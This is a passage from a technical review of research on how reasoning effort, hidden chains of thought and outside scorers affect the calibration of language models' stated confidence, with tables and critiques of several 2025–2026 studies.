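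The example also shows why a correction fitted at one effort setting may fail at another. A user who found a gap of 0.45 on the facts at low effort might subtract 0.45 from every confidence. At high effort, the corrected confidences would average 0.47, while accuracy is 0.42. On the science problems, subtracting the low-effort gap of 0.25 would make the model underconfident at high effort, with a mean confidence of 0.67 and an accuracy of 0.72.

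If a model is overconfident in some bins and underconfident in others, the equation doesn't hold, and the ECE is larger than the gap between mean confidence and accuracy. Gaps of opposite sign cancel in the averages but not in the ECE, so the ECE can never be smaller.

### Higher effort on Claude 3.7 Sonnet and o3-mini

*Reasoning about Uncertainty* (Mei, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested four reasoning models through their providers' interfaces, using five datasets. The models were Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek R1, o3-mini and an experimental Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking. ARC-Challenge and five subjects from MMLU, including professional medicine and international law, were easy for these models. GPQA (graduate-level science), StrategyQA (questions with unstated intermediate steps) and SimpleQA were harder. All but SimpleQA are multiple-choice.

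Each question went out with four styles of prompt, all of which asked for a confidence between 0 and 100:

- The basic prompt asked only for an answer and a confidence.
- The chain-of-thought prompt told the model to analyse the question step by step.
- The multi-step prompt asked for a confidence at each step as well as at the end.
- The top-K prompt asked for five best guesses, each with a probability, and then a final answer.

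The style of prompt made little difference on average. Mei and colleagues attribute this to the models' training, which leads them to write a chain of thought whether or not the prompt asks for one. Asking for five guesses somewhat lowered the calibration error of o3-mini, DeepSeek R1 and Gemini, but it made Claude less accurate and less well calibrated.

The models usually stated more than 85% confidence, even for wrong answers. This caused little miscalibration on ARC-Challenge and MMLU, because the models got over 90% right. Accuracy was about 10 to 20 points lower on StrategyQA and GPQA and below 40% on SimpleQA, and the ECE rose as accuracy fell. For Gemini the correlation between accuracy and ECE across the datasets was −1, as it would be for a model that states the same high confidence on everything. Claude's correlation was weaker, at −0.69, so its confidence apparently adjusted somewhat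 to the difficulty of the questions. The −0.69 is a rough estimate because it comes from only five datasets.

The effort test covered only Claude 3.7 Sonnet and o3-mini, because the other two models' interfaces gave too little control over chain length. For o3-mini, the researchers used OpenAI's low, medium and high settings. They estimated how many tokens each setting corresponds to and gave Claude those numbers as thinking budgets. They averaged the two models' results.

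On GPQA, accuracy rose by 10.8% from low to high effort and the ECE fell by 5.5%. If these are percentage points and both models were overconfident throughout, mean confidence must have risen by about 5 points, so calibration improved only because accuracy rose more than confidence did. On StrategyQA, neither accuracy nor ECE changed much. On SimpleQA, accuracy rose a little and the ECE rose by considerably more.

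Averaged over all the datasets, higher effort improved both accuracy and calibration, but the paper's abstract states that reasoning models become even more overconfident with deeper reasoning. That conclusion is based partly on SimpleQA and partly on a test of only the questions that a model answered wrongly at every effort level. On these questions, ECE rose by 7 points for o3-mini and 2 points for Claude from low to high effort.

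Accuracy on these questions is zero by construction, so the ECE is the average confidence. o3-mini's average confidence in its persistent errors therefore rose by 7 points and Claude's by 2, which is some evidence against the hope that a model given more time will begin to doubt a wrong answer. But users also need to know how confidence in right answers changed. If it rose by more than 7 points, the scores would separate right from wrong better than before. The reported metrics are the ECE and the maximum calibration error, which is the gap in the single worst bin, and neither measures how well confidence ranks right answers above wrong ones.

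Over all questions, the maximum calibration error fell with higher effort. Mei and colleagues attribute this to the few answers in the worst bins moving into fuller bins, where they count for less. The share of answers in the 90% to 95% bin grew, and accuracy within that bin fell.

At higher effort, the models also followed the requested answer format less often, especially on science questions with many equations. A program that extracts the confidence from the reply will therefore fail to extract it more often at high effort, probably on harder questions.

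In the 2026 conference version of the paper, Mei and colleagues suggest that when a problem is too hard, the model's token probabilities collapse onto the most likely path, which raises confidence without improving the answer.

The studies still disagree about whether models become more or less confident as they think, and the arithmetic of the ECE cannot settle this. When Yoon and colleagues cut chains short on factual questions, accuracy hardly changed and calibration improved as the chain progressed, so their open models must have become less confident. On SimpleQA, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and o3-mini seem to have become more confident. A chain cut off halfway differs from a finished chain written at low effort because it may end before the model raises doubts. Yoon and colleagues also asked for a labelled class, whereas Mei and colleagues asked for a number, which tends to produce more overconfidence.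 None of the experiments described here varied these factors one at a time on a hosted model.

### A second pass that reviews the first

Mei and colleagues also used the extra tokens for a review. The model first answered the question and stated its confidence. A fresh session of the same model then received the question, the answer and the reasoning, and stated its confidence that the answer was right. The prompt did not ask for a new answer because the researchers wanted the review to focus on the reasoning and worried that an uncertain model would waver between options.

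The review prompt had three versions. The neutral version told the model to think about the reasoning and give a confidence. The critical version told it to identify flaws. The strictest version also told it to identify flaws, but left out the first stage's confidence so that the model had no number to follow.

One example is a SimpleQA question about the year the artist Jasper Johns commissioned Richard Serra to make a splash piece. The first answer was 1961, with 75% confidence, based on guesses from the artists' biographies. The reviewer lowered the confidence to 20% because the reasoning relied on guesses rather than facts. The correct year is 1969.

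On a GPQA question about two chemical rearrangements, the review worked less well. All three models chose a wrong option:

| Model | First answer | Neutral review | Critical review | Strictest review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3-mini | 95 | 95 | 75 | 80 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 90 | 95 | 95 | 95 |

DeepSeek R1's confidence started at 95 and stayed there after both the neutral and the critical review. Claude's reviewer rechecked the chemistry, found the argument sound, and raised the confidence in a wrong answer by five points with either prompt.

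The averages over GPQA, StrategyQA and SimpleQA show a similar pattern. The neutral review raised the ECE slightly. The critical and strictest reviews lowered it, except on StrategyQA, where the strictest review raised it. Calibration improved for o3-mini and DeepSeek R1, with the largest gains on SimpleQA. Claude became worse calibrated, particularly on StrategyQA and SimpleQA, and the share of its confidences between 90% and 95% nearly doubled. The experiment excluded Gemini because its interface gave too little support for analysing the reasoning.

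Part of the gain for o3-mini and DeepSeek R1 may come from the fact that prompting a model to find flaws lowers its confidence in most answers, right or wrong. If a model states 85% confidence on average and gets 35% of answers right, taking 20 points off every answer lowers its ECE from 0.50 to 0.30 without making its confidence any better at distinguishing right answers from wrong ones. The rise in ECE on StrategyQA fits this explanation, since a general reduction hurts calibration when most answers are right. A user with some checked questions could get the same reduction by subtracting a constant. The review is more useful than that only if it lowers confidence more for wrong answers than for right ones, which ECE doesn't measure.

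The review also needs the chain of thought as input. When the chain is hidden, the researchers added an instruction to the prompt: "You must include your reasoning trace in your response." On the chemistry question, o3-mini returned four short numbered points. This account was written for the reader and may leave out hesitations and rejected alternatives from the hidden chain, which would help a reviewer most. The method is even less dependable with Anthropic's recent models, which the company warns may refuse such requests. A user of a 2026 model would often have to review the answer and its visible justification alone.

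### Thinking longer about what experts believe

Lacombe, Wu and Dilworth (2025), in *Don't Think Twice! Over-Reasoning Impairs Confidence Calibration*, varied the thinking budget much more finely, from 0 to 24,576 tokens, on one hosted model, Gemini 2.5 Flash. They collected 8,094 statements from the reports of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, each labeled with the experts' confidence in it. They gave the model 300 of these statements without the labels and asked it whether the experts' confidence was low, medium, high or very high.

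To measure overconfidence, they scored the four labels from 0 to 3 and compared the average of the model's labels with the average of the experts'. Gemini 2.5 Flash's average was 6% too high without thinking and 21.3% too high with a thinking budget of 384 tokens. A second dataset used 1,053 substances and exposures that the International Agency for Research on Cancer has sorted by the strength of the evidence that they cause cancer. On that dataset, the model's average was 15.6% too high without thinking and 35.6% too high with 320 tokens.

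Accuracy on the climate statements was 41.7% without thinking, peaked at 45.0% with a budget of between 64 and 192 tokens, fell to 35.7% at 768 tokens, and returned to 41.7% at the maximum budget. With 300 statements, the standard error of an accuracy near 45% is about 3 points, so the early gain of 3.3 points could be due to chance, but the later drop of 9.3 points is less likely to be. On the cancer data, any thinking lowered accuracy, which fell from 66.9% to 62.4%.

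This result bears only indirectly on calibration in the usual sense. The model had to guess how confident the experts were in a statement, not how likely its own guess was to be right. If the experts gave a statement medium confidence and the model answers "high", that counts as overconfidence in this test. But if the model had added that it was only 45% sure of the label, and 45% of the labels it gave with that confidence were right, it would be perfectly calibrated about its own answers. Conversely, a model's labels could show no overall bias relative to the experts' while the model claims to be certain of each one, including those it gets wrong.

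The test does show that longer thinking can shift a model's judgement towards stronger claims without making it more accurate. Lacombe and colleagues think that the model lacked evidence rather than time. When they let Gemini 2.5 Flash search the web, its accuracy rose from 45.0% to 88.3%. Some of this gain may come from the model finding the original sentence with its label, since the reports are public. Even so, the result resembles the one on SimpleQA, where more thinking about facts the model didn't know produced few additional right answers.

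### A theory of drift and a small test of it

In *Calibration Drift Under Reasoning*, Hiremath and Hiremath (2026) propose that thinking generally lowers the ECE up to some critical budget because it corrects superficial mistakes. Beyond that budget, they argue, the ECE rises again because the model has settled on an answer and keeps collecting reasons for it.

Their explanation assumes that a model picks a hypothesis early in its chain and conditions every later token on it, so text that supports the hypothesis becomes more and more likely. The model then reports a confidence that depends on how consistent the chain looks. Because the first hypothesis determines whether the answer is right, longer thinking raises confidence without improving accuracy. Suppose the first hypothesis is wrong on 40% of questions. If longer thinking raises confidence in those wrong answers from 0.80 to 0.95,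 the average gap between confidence and accuracy grows by 0.4 × 0.15 = 0.06.

The weak point is the assumption that a model keeps its first hypothesis. Reasoning models do abandon answers partway through a chain of thought, which is one reason higher effort makes them more accurate. Hiremath and Hiremath concede that real models can revise their first hypothesis, and they describe their propositions as stylised.

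Other work lends some support to the idea that confidence follows commitment. Welch, Konuk and Smith (2026), in *The Cost of Reasoning*, found that reasoning made the likelihood of the answer's tokens less useful for ranking the answers of vision-language models, which respond to images as well as text. *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (2026) covers four reasoning models, including Gemini 3 Flash and gpt-oss-120b, on SimpleQA and three sets of very hard questions. The models' stated confidence reflected how firmly they had settled on an answer more than whether the answer was right. The theory starts from this link, but the finding leaves open whether commitment grows as a model thinks for longer.

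The experiment by Hiremath and Hiremath is too weak to settle the matter. They wrote 47 trick questions in 21 categories, such as a frog that climbs three metres of a wall by day and slides back two by night. They put them to Llama-3.1-8B, an ordinary open model with 8 billion parameters, and set the amount of reasoning through the prompt, from a direct answer to a full solution with several approaches and checks. A follow-up message then asked for a confidence between 0 and 1. Each question ran three times at each level. The mean confidence in this table is the sum of the accuracy and the gap that they report:

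| Reasoning requested | Accuracy | Mean confidence | Gap | Reported ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.461 | 0.954 | 0.493 | 0.044 |
| Light | 0.732 | 0.981 | 0.249 | 0.104 |
| Medium | 0.653 | 0.989 | 0.336 | 0.050 |
| Heavy | 0.739 | 0.984 | 0.245 | 0.015 |

The reported ECE does not follow the predicted curve. It was highest with light reasoning and lowest with heavy reasoning, where the theory predicts that confidence will diverge from accuracy. Hiremath and Hiremath call this partial drift and note that their sample is too small for firm conclusions.

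The ECE column has a more serious problem. An ECE can't be smaller than the gap between mean confidence and accuracy, but every value in the column is smaller. One model has a mean confidence of 0.954 and an accuracy of 0.461, so its ECE must be at least 0.493, but the reported value is 0.044. Averaging over the three runs can't produce such a difference. The calculation is probably wrong, or the columns describe different sets of answers.

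The 8B model stated between 95% and 99% confidence at every reasoning level, so nearly all of the change in its calibration gap came from accuracy. Heavy reasoning halved the gap compared with no reasoning because the model got many more questions right. Medium reasoning had lower accuracy and a larger gap than light reasoning, which may be a real effect or noise.

These figures need caution because only 574 of 1,368 responses (42%) contained a usable answer and confidence. A model that is unsure may be more likely to hedge instead of giving a number, so the usable responses may overstate its confidence. A larger model, Llama-3.3-70B, ran only without reasoning, where it got 82.5% right with a gap of 0.155. These results don't show how its calibration would change with more thinking.

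Hiremath and Hiremath also propose a rule for stopping early. At regular points in the chain, a program would prompt the model for its current answer and confidence, and separately estimate the true chance of success, for example from the agreement between several continuations. It would end the chain once confidence exceeded the estimate by more than 0.10. They haven't tested the rule, and they point out that it fails when all the continuations agree on the same wrong answer. It also requires access to the unfinished chain, so a user of a hosted model could only imitate it by resending the question at successive effort settings and paying for each run.

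### Effort settings on newer models

More recent tests cover models from late 2025 and 2026, but they mostly measure something other than confidence in a single right answer. In two of them, the model gives an interval, which is a lower and an upper bound for an unknown number. The share of intervals that contain the true value is called coverage, and well-calibrated 90% intervals have 90% coverage.

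*QuantSightBench* (2026) tests forecasts of quantities at low, medium and high effort, with background information in the prompt. Higher effort generally improved coverage and narrowed the intervals. GPT-5.1 gained very little, and the paper concludes that for models that already perform well, more reasoning tends to narrow the intervals without necessarily capturing more true values. In a separate comparison, GPT-5.1, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro all fell short of the requested coverage at 80%, 90% and 95%, and the shortfall was larger at higher levels.

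*Bayesian Elicitation with LLMs* (2026) reports that, pooled across its reasoning models, higher reasoning effort did not significantly change coverage (p = 0.25) or the likelihood that the models assigned to the true values (p = 0.22). The intervals did become wider at higher effort (p = 0.001), but not enough to improve coverage significantly. One reason may be that the intervals were in the wrong place. On the study's health statistics, the models' median estimate was 18.0%, while the true median was 40.3%. An interval around an estimate that is far too low must be very wide to include the true value.

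The two results can both be right. The forecasting prompts in *QuantSightBench* supplied background information that a longer chain could use. For the health statistics, the model had to rely on what it had learned about the population in training, and it seems to have defaulted to low values. If so, more reasoning helps when the model has information to reason from, as it did on GPQA, and does little when the model lacks a fact.

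Higher effort can also lead a model with tools to gather more evidence. *From Narrative to Auditable Forecasts* (2026) tested GPT-5.4 at three effort levels on 90 questions from the prediction market Polymarket that were due to resolve in May 2026. A plain method, in which the model thinks and searches the web as it likes, had a markedly worse Brier score at low effort. A structured method, which splits each forecast into factors and searches for evidence on each, had fairly stable scores across the levels. It beat the plain method at all three, and at medium and high effort it used far fewer searches. The Brier score combines accuracy and calibration, so these results don't show which of them got worse at low effort.

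*Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know?* (2025) makes the strongest claim that more reasoning harms calibration in a recent model. It tested several models on 300 questions from the prediction market Kalshi. GPT-5.2 at its extra-high effort setting had the worst ECE, 0.395, and Claude Opus 4.5 had the best, 0.120, though their accuracies were close (65.3% and 69.3%). The paper attributes the difference to extended reasoning, but it compares models from two companies, not two settings of one model, so differences in training, prompt handling or the models themselves could explain the gap.

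GPT-5.2's scores are also too poor for overconfidence alone to explain. A model that was completely certain of every answer and got 65.3% right would have an ECE and a Brier score of 0.347. GPT-5.2 had 0.395 and 0.433. Either it gave low probabilities to many outcomes that it predicted correctly, or the scoring used its numbers incorrectly, for instance by treating its confidence in a "no" as the probability of "yes".

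## How much of the confidence signal is lost when the chain is hidden?

Hiding the chain may lose little of the confidence signal, provided the model states its confidence after it has finished thinking. In a test with an open model, an outside reader of the full chain ranked the answers about as well as the model's stated confidence did. But researchers don't seem to have measured the loss directly, which would mean scoring the same answers with the chain, with a summary of it, and with neither.

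### The whole chain

Podolak and Verma wanted to find out where a model's stated confidence comes from. The model might be reporting an internal estimate of its own certainty, or it might have nothing to report until it has written the possible answers into its chain. In the second case, confidence stated without a chain should be almost worthless, and it should improve as the chain grows.

The experiment used one model, DeepSeek R1-32B, which is the same model as R1-Distill-Qwen-32B in Yoon and colleagues' experiments. The 270 questions came from five datasets. They were 99 school mathematics problems, 26 competition problems from AIME 2024, 106 factual questions from TriviaQA and SimpleQA, and 39 MMLU questions without their answer options. To control the length of the chain, a program added the word "Wait" whenever the model tried to stop early. When the token budget ran out, the program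 ended the chain, and the model had to answer and give a confidence between 0% and 100%.

Without a chain, the stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.56, barely better than guessing. With 100 to 500 reasoning tokens, the AUROC reached 0.80 and accuracy rose from about 40% to 63%. The model's average confidence in right answers stayed near 95%, while its confidence in wrong answers fell to about 80%. On the factual questions, longer chains didn't produce more right answers, but the stated confidence still separated right answers from wrong ones more reliably.

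Podolak and Verma compared this with semantic entropy, which measures how much a model's answers vary when it answers the same question several times. They sampled ten answers per question without any reasoning, and GPT-4o-mini grouped the answers that had the same meaning. If p_k is the share of answers in group k, the entropy is

$$H = -\sum_k p_k \ln p_k$$

Ten answers with the same meaning give an entropy of 0, and a split of seven to three gives 0.61. Higher entropy means less confidence. The answer from the largest group counts as the model's answer. Ten short answers took about 220 tokens in total, so the fair comparison is with a single chain of about that length:

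| Questions | Method | Tokens | Accuracy | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | Stated confidence, no chain | 15 | 0.39 | 0.56 |
| All | Stated confidence, short chain | 223 | 0.55 | 0.72 |
| All | Semantic entropy | 218 | 0.37 | 0.88 |
| Facts | Stated confidence, no chain | 16 | 0.51 | 0.66 |
| Facts | Stated confidence, short chain | 223 | 0.53 | 0.84 |
| Facts | Semantic entropy | 177 | 0.47 | 0.89 |
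| Mathematics | Stated confidence, no chain | 15 | 0.27 | 0.59 |
| Mathematics | Stated confidence, short chain | 222 | 0.56 | 0.73 |
| Mathematics | Semantic entropy | 241 | 0.25 | 0.86 |

On facts, a chain of about 200 tokens nearly closed the gap. On mathematics, stated confidence needed about 3,500 tokens to get as close.

The AUROCs in the table describe different sets of answers, because semantic entropy ranked the answers that the model gave without thinking and stated confidence ranked those it gave after a chain. When a model guesses at a mathematics problem, its wrong answers probably vary from sample to sample, which makes them easy to detect by disagreement. A chain corrects many of these errors, and the ones that remain may be harder to detect. The method with the higher AUROC can also give the user fewer right answers. Out of 100 mathematics problems, the model gets 25 right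 without thinking, however well semantic entropy ranks its answers, and 56 right after a short chain.

The second experiment tested whether the chain alone contains the confidence signal. GPT-4o-mini, the reader, listed every answer that the model had considered in the chain and turned the list into lettered options. It then predicted in one letter which option the model would choose. Podolak and Verma computed the entropy of the letter probabilities with the formula above. The entropy is 0.10 if the reader gives 0.98 to one option and 0.02 to another, and 0.61 if it is split 0.7 to 0.3.

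The reader's entropy had an AUROC of 0.841 on chains of about 3,400 tokens, and the model's stated confidence had 0.851. Each AUROC has a standard error of about 0.02 with 270 questions, so the two scores are indistinguishable. Podolak and Verma conclude that the model has no usable confidence until it has explored the alternatives in text, and that the confidence it then states is little more than a summary of them.

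The experiments support a weaker conclusion than that. Even without a chain, the AUROC on factual questions was 0.66, so the model had some usable confidence before it explored anything. The experiments also measured only the model's stated confidence. Its hidden states, the internal numbers from which it computes each token, could hold information about its certainty that its stated confidence leaves out.

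The reader's scores also match the model's less closely than the two AUROCs suggest. Their rank correlation was 0.57, so the two rankings share only about a third of their variance. The reader and the model may give high confidence to different wrong answers even if their scores are equally good overall. If they do, a user with the chain might do better by combining both scores than by using either one, but Podolak and Verma didn't test this.

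The system prompt told the model to keep re-evaluating its confidence as it reasoned. This probably helped the reader, because the chain contained remarks about confidence that it could use directly. In the paper's example, the model has to name the town with the Fitzwilliam Museum. It considers Oxford, rules it out, settles on Cambridge and writes "My confidence is high". Chains written without such a prompt may contain fewer of these remarks.

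The prompt also told GPT-4o-mini to add the correct answer to the list of options. This lengthened the list only when the reasoning model hadn't considered the correct answer, which meant its own answer was certain to be wrong. The extra option can raise the entropy in those cases, so part of the reader's AUROC may come from the answer key.

The near-tie is still good news for users of hosted models. The model has access to its own chain, and its stated confidence ranked answers about as well as an outside reader did. Users can also instruct the model to keep re-evaluating its confidence, although they can't check whether the hidden chain follows the instruction.

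### The trajectory method

A reader model judges a chain's content, but a program can also score the chain by its position in an embedding space. An embedding model turns text into a list of numbers, and texts with similar meanings get similar lists. *Measuring Black-Box Confidence via Reasoning Trajectories* (Boubnovski Martell, Stoisser and colleagues, 2026) uses these lists to measure how closely a chain approaches one of the possible answers to a multiple-choice question.

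The method has four steps:

1. The model answers the question four times in free text, without seeing the options.
2. A program cuts each text into overlapping windows of 30 words, starting a new one every 15 words, and embeds each window.
3. The program embeds the options too, and measures the distance from the second-to-last window of each text to every option.
4. It averages the distances over the four texts and picks the nearest option.

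If D_j is the average distance to option j and ŷ is the nearest option, the confidence is

$$\mathrm{Geo} = \frac{e^{\beta D_{\hat y}}}{\sum_j e^{\beta D_j}}$$

The single parameter β is estimated from questions with known answers. It is negative when nearer options are more likely to be right, and it was about −25 for Gemini 3.1 Pro on MedQA, a set of medical exam questions. For example, if the distances to four options are 0.30, 0.36, 0.38 and 0.40, then with β = −25 the confidence in the first option is 0.69. If all four distances were equal, it would be 0.25.

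| Dataset | Gemini 3.1 Pro: AUROC | Claude Sonnet 4.6: AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| MedQA | 0.821 | 0.753 |
| GPQA | 0.710 | 0.750 |

These AUROCs are for the option the program picked, which can differ from the model's own answer. The GPQA figure for Gemini covers only 117 of the 198 questions, because the program couldn't extract a usable short answer for the rest. On GPQA, a composite built around this score did about as well as the agreement score over the same four samples (0.701 against 0.690 for Gemini, 0.727 against 0.747 for Claude).

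The last window worked normally on MedQA and MMLU-Pro, but on GPQA it lay closer to wrong options than to right ones, probably because a model restates its answer at the end whether or not it is correct. The second-to-last window, which Boubnovski Martell and colleagues had chosen before they ran this comparison, worked in all six combinations of model and dataset.

The method can't detect an error if none of the four texts raises the correct option. The texts may then all agree on the same wrong option, which produces a high score. Boubnovski Martell and colleagues found that wrong answers scored higher when no sample had raised the correct option than when at least one had. Right answers still tended to score above these shared errors, with AUROCs from 0.61 to 0.88, so the problem is smaller for someone who only wants to separate right answers from wrong ones.

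Their best results combine the geometric score with the model's stated confidence and a third score called coverage. With four samples, the combination had a median AUROC of 0.78, compared with 0.71 for agreement over eight samples. But a user probably couldn't compute coverage. As the paper describes it, a second model proposes possible answers and a judge model checks whether the correct one is among them, which requires the answer key.

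The method needs a chain, but it doesn't have to be the hidden one. Neither Gemini 3.1 Pro nor Claude Sonnet 4.6 returns its raw chain, and both were prompted to explain their reasoning step by step in the reply, so the scored texts were apparently explanations written for a reader. A user could ask for the same explanation but would not know how closely it follows the hidden chain.

The method needs a visible explanation. A text of 1,000 words gives about 65 windows, but a 20-word answer doesn't fill one. Without an explanation, the only text left to embed is the restated answer, which is the part that misled the score on GPQA. The method also needs a fixed list of options, which most users' questions don't have.

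### A summary

Researchers do not seem to have tested whether a reasoning summary keeps the confidence signal. Podolak and Verma's reader saw the whole chain, and Boubnovski Martell and colleagues scored explanations in the reply. A test would be easy to run on an open model. A second model would summarise each chain, the reader would score the summaries, and the difference between that AUROC and the one for the full chains would be the loss.

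There is reason to expect a loss, because the reader's entropy depends on the rival answers it finds in the text. If a chain seriously considers two answers and the summary mentions only the winner, the reader's probabilities may go from 0.7 and 0.3 to 0.98 and 0.02. The entropy would then fall from 0.61 to 0.10, making a doubtful answer look safe. In Yoon and colleagues' edited chains, removing alternatives and backtracking did the most damage to calibration.

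Experiments on full chains suggest that tone is a poor guide to a model's confidence even before a summariser has rewritten the text, so users may be misled if they trust a summary less because it sounds hesitant. Gani, Meskin and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Faithful Confidence Expression in Large Reasoning Models*, compared how decisive a chain sounds with how confident the model is internally. They split each chain into steps and had Gemini 2.5 Flash rate the wording of each step from 0 (very hesitant) to 1 (very decisive). On short texts, these ratings correlated strongly with human ones (0.884).

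Internal confidence has no single accepted measure, so they used three:

- The token measure looks at the five most probable tokens at each position. It is high when one token has nearly all the probability, and low when several are plausible.
- The hidden-state measure combines the probabilities of the tokens in a step with the links between that step and the previous one. It then keeps a running average, in which the current step counts for 40% and the history for 60%, so that early doubt carries over.
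- The resampling measure restarts the model from a partial chain. For each step, the model receives the question and all earlier steps and writes ten new continuations of up to 200 tokens. The score is the share of continuations that a judge finds consistent with the original step.

Restarting from the same point keeps everything before the step constant. Resampling the whole chain would be less informative, because two chains for the same question may proceed in a different order and have no matching steps. To limit computation, Gani and colleagues tested at most 20 steps per chain, which can still require 200 continuations and 40,000 tokens.

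These are the averages for QwQ-32B, an open reasoning model:

| Dataset | Accuracy | Decisiveness of wording | Token measure | Hidden-state measure | Resampling measure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME (competition mathematics) | 0.869 | 0.753 | 0.795 | 0.885 | 0.787 |
| LegalBench (legal reasoning) | 0.823 | 0.624 | 0.737 | 0.766 | 0.809 |
| MuSR (multi-step puzzles and stories) | 0.653 | 0.541 | 0.665 | 0.736 | 0.806 |
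| SuperGPQA (graduate-level questions) | 0.467 | 0.676 | 0.668 | 0.859 | 0.699 |
| HLE (expert questions) | 0.112 | 0.545 | 0.607 | 0.820 | 0.700 |

The wording was about as decisive on HLE, where the model got 11% right, as on MuSR, where it got 65% right. It was more decisive on SuperGPQA than on LegalBench, although the model was far less accurate on SuperGPQA.

The three internal measures also disagree about the same chains. The hidden-state measure is lowest on LegalBench and MuSR, the two sets on which the resampling measure is highest. The token measure follows accuracy fairly well for QwQ-32B but not for an 8-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, where it is 0.843 on SuperGPQA (40% accuracy) and 0.674 on LegalBench (76% accuracy). So even a provider with full access to the model would have to choose which measure to trust, and the choice would change the result.

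Across individual steps, the confidence expressed in the wording correlated moderately with the token measure (rank correlation 0.445) and only weakly with the hidden-state (0.210) and resampling (0.163) measures. Asking the models to express their uncertainty faithfully raised accuracy somewhat but barely changed how well their wording matched their internal confidence.

Reasoning training can widen the gap between the confidence a model expresses in words and its internal confidence. Gani and colleagues compared two ordinary open models with versions fine-tuned on long chains from DeepSeek-R1. On SuperGPQA, the decisiveness of Llama-3.1-8B's wording fell from 0.804 to 0.463 after fine-tuning, while the token measure rose from 0.739 to 0.787 and the hidden-state measure from 0.841 to 0.888. The fine-tuned model wrote many more phrases of hesitation and self-correction, yet it was internally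 no less confident. The result for Qwen2.5-7B is less clear-cut because the token measure also fell, from 0.909 to 0.822, though by much less than decisiveness, which fell from 0.959 to 0.584.

A phrase like "Wait, let me check" may therefore be partly a habit of style that the model learned from other models' chains. A different model writes Anthropic's summaries, so a hesitant phrase in one of them may also reflect the summariser's choice of words. Resampling from a partial chain could test a doubtful step directly, but users of a hosted model can't do this when the provider hides the chain.

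Gani and colleagues compared wording with internal confidence and didn't test how well wording separates right answers from wrong ones, so these results don't show that wording is useless for predicting errors.

### The answer alone

A user who has only the question and the answer can pass both to another model to estimate confidence in the answer. Hayes, Pal and colleagues (2026) trained a small model to do this in *Pinocchio*. They collected 32,419 answers, each labeled right or wrong, to questions from 20 test sets, 11 of which include images. The answers came from seven models, including GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5-mini.

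Pinocchio reads the name of the test set, the name of the model, the question and the first part of the answer, up to 800 characters. It then responds with one of two tokens, (i) for wrong and (ii) for right. If z₁ and z₂ are the scores that it assigns to these tokens, the probability that the answer is right is

$$P(\text{right}) = \frac{e^{z_2}}{e^{z_1} + e^{z_2}}$$

The answer includes any reasoning that the provider's interface exposes, but Hayes and colleagues don't report separate results for answers with and without such text. On new questions answered by the same seven models, the AUROC was 0.862. The table compares Pinocchio with other methods on 1,953 answers:

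| Score | AUROC | Brier | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | 0.610 | 0.326 | 0.299 |
| Stated confidence, corrected on labelled answers | 0.644 | 0.231 | 0.009 |
| Stated confidence and answer length, combined | 0.649 | 0.229 | 0.021 |
| GPT-5-mini as judge, without training | 0.532 | 0.257 | 0.110 |
| Pinocchio | 0.863 | 0.164 | 0.107 |

GPT-5-mini was hardly better than guessing at judging other models' answers, so an outside judge's usefulness seems to come from training on labelled answers. Corrected stated confidence has a much lower ECE than Pinocchio but is far worse at ranking answers.

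The comparison is probably unfair to stated confidence. Hayes and colleagues showed the model its question and answer in a separate request and asked for a number between 0 and 100. The model therefore seems to have judged its answer without the hidden chain that produced it. Podolak and Verma's results suggest that confidence stated at the end of the chain would have done better.

Part of Pinocchio's AUROC comes from recognising hard questions. If models get 17% of HLE questions right and 88% of those in another test set, a scorer can rank answers fairly well just by telling the two sets apart. When Hayes and colleagues removed the names of the test set and the model, the AUROC fell from 0.863 to 0.813. The lower figure is more realistic for users' own questions, which don't come with the name of a test set. The average AUROC within a single test set was 0.793.

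Pinocchio's AUROC was 0.726 when it ranked only answers to the same question against each other, which removes the effect of question difficulty. This test used 397 questions that some models had answered correctly and others had not. Pinocchio can therefore extract some information from the answer itself, but clearly less than the headline figure suggests. Words like "maybe" or "I think" contribute almost none of it, since deleting them from every answer changed the AUROC by less than 0.002.

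The length of the visible text matters up to a point:

| Characters of the answer that Pinocchio sees | AUROC |
|---|---|
| 200 | 0.790 |
| 400 | 0.836 |
| 800 | 0.863 |
| 1,600 | 0.869 |
| 3,000 | 0.869 |

A user who wants to score answers this way should therefore ask for a short justification, because a bare answer gives the scorer less text. A longer justification adds little, at least for a scorer that learned from 800 characters.

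Hayes and colleagues then tested Pinocchio on thirteen models whose answers it had never seen, and the average AUROC was 0.814. At least some of the thirteen were reasoning models. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-32B scored 0.802, Gemini 3.1 Pro 0.863 and GPT-6 Astra 0.804. The paper doesn't state the reasoning settings, but OpenAI's guide lists GPT-6 Astra among the models that can't turn reasoning off, so its answers presumably followed a hidden chain. Claude Opus 4.6 had the lowest AUROC of the thirteen, at 0.783. Pinocchio needs varied training data to generalise well. A version trained on only the four most capable of the seven models averaged 0.649 on eleven of the unseen models, and adding the three weaker ones raised this to 0.814.

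The results on hard questions are mixed. Hayes and colleagues sorted the test sets by how many answers were right:

| Share of right answers | Number of test sets | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| 65% or more | 8 | 0.724 |
| 40% to 65% | 5 | 0.909 |
| Under 40% | 7 | 0.840 |

On this count, Pinocchio did worst on the easy sets. But the paper also describes the most difficult sets as Pinocchio's weakest point, because even correct answers there contain hedges. The difference arises partly because the group of hard sets pools very different ones. The AUROC was 0.871 on olympiad mathematics, 0.766 on the text questions of HLE and 0.557 on its image questions. A second analysis in the same paper gives 0.616 for HLE. The AUROC on GPQA was only 0.653, although the models got 71% of those questions right. The errors also differ by subject. On HLE, Pinocchio gave more than half of the rare correct answers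 a probability below 0.2, and on GPQA and two professional and scientific sets it gave about a fifth of the wrong answers a probability above 0.8.

Hayes and colleagues also computed semantic entropy for the DeepSeek model that Podolak and Verma used. On their hard questions, the AUROC was 0.479, compared with 0.88 in the earlier experiment. They attribute such failures to models repeating the same wrong argument in every sample, and to software that can't reliably group long answers by meaning. With an ordinary 8B model, the same procedure reached 0.740 on TriviaQA, where answers are short. So the advantage Podolak and Verma found for semantic entropy may not extend to harder questions with long answers.

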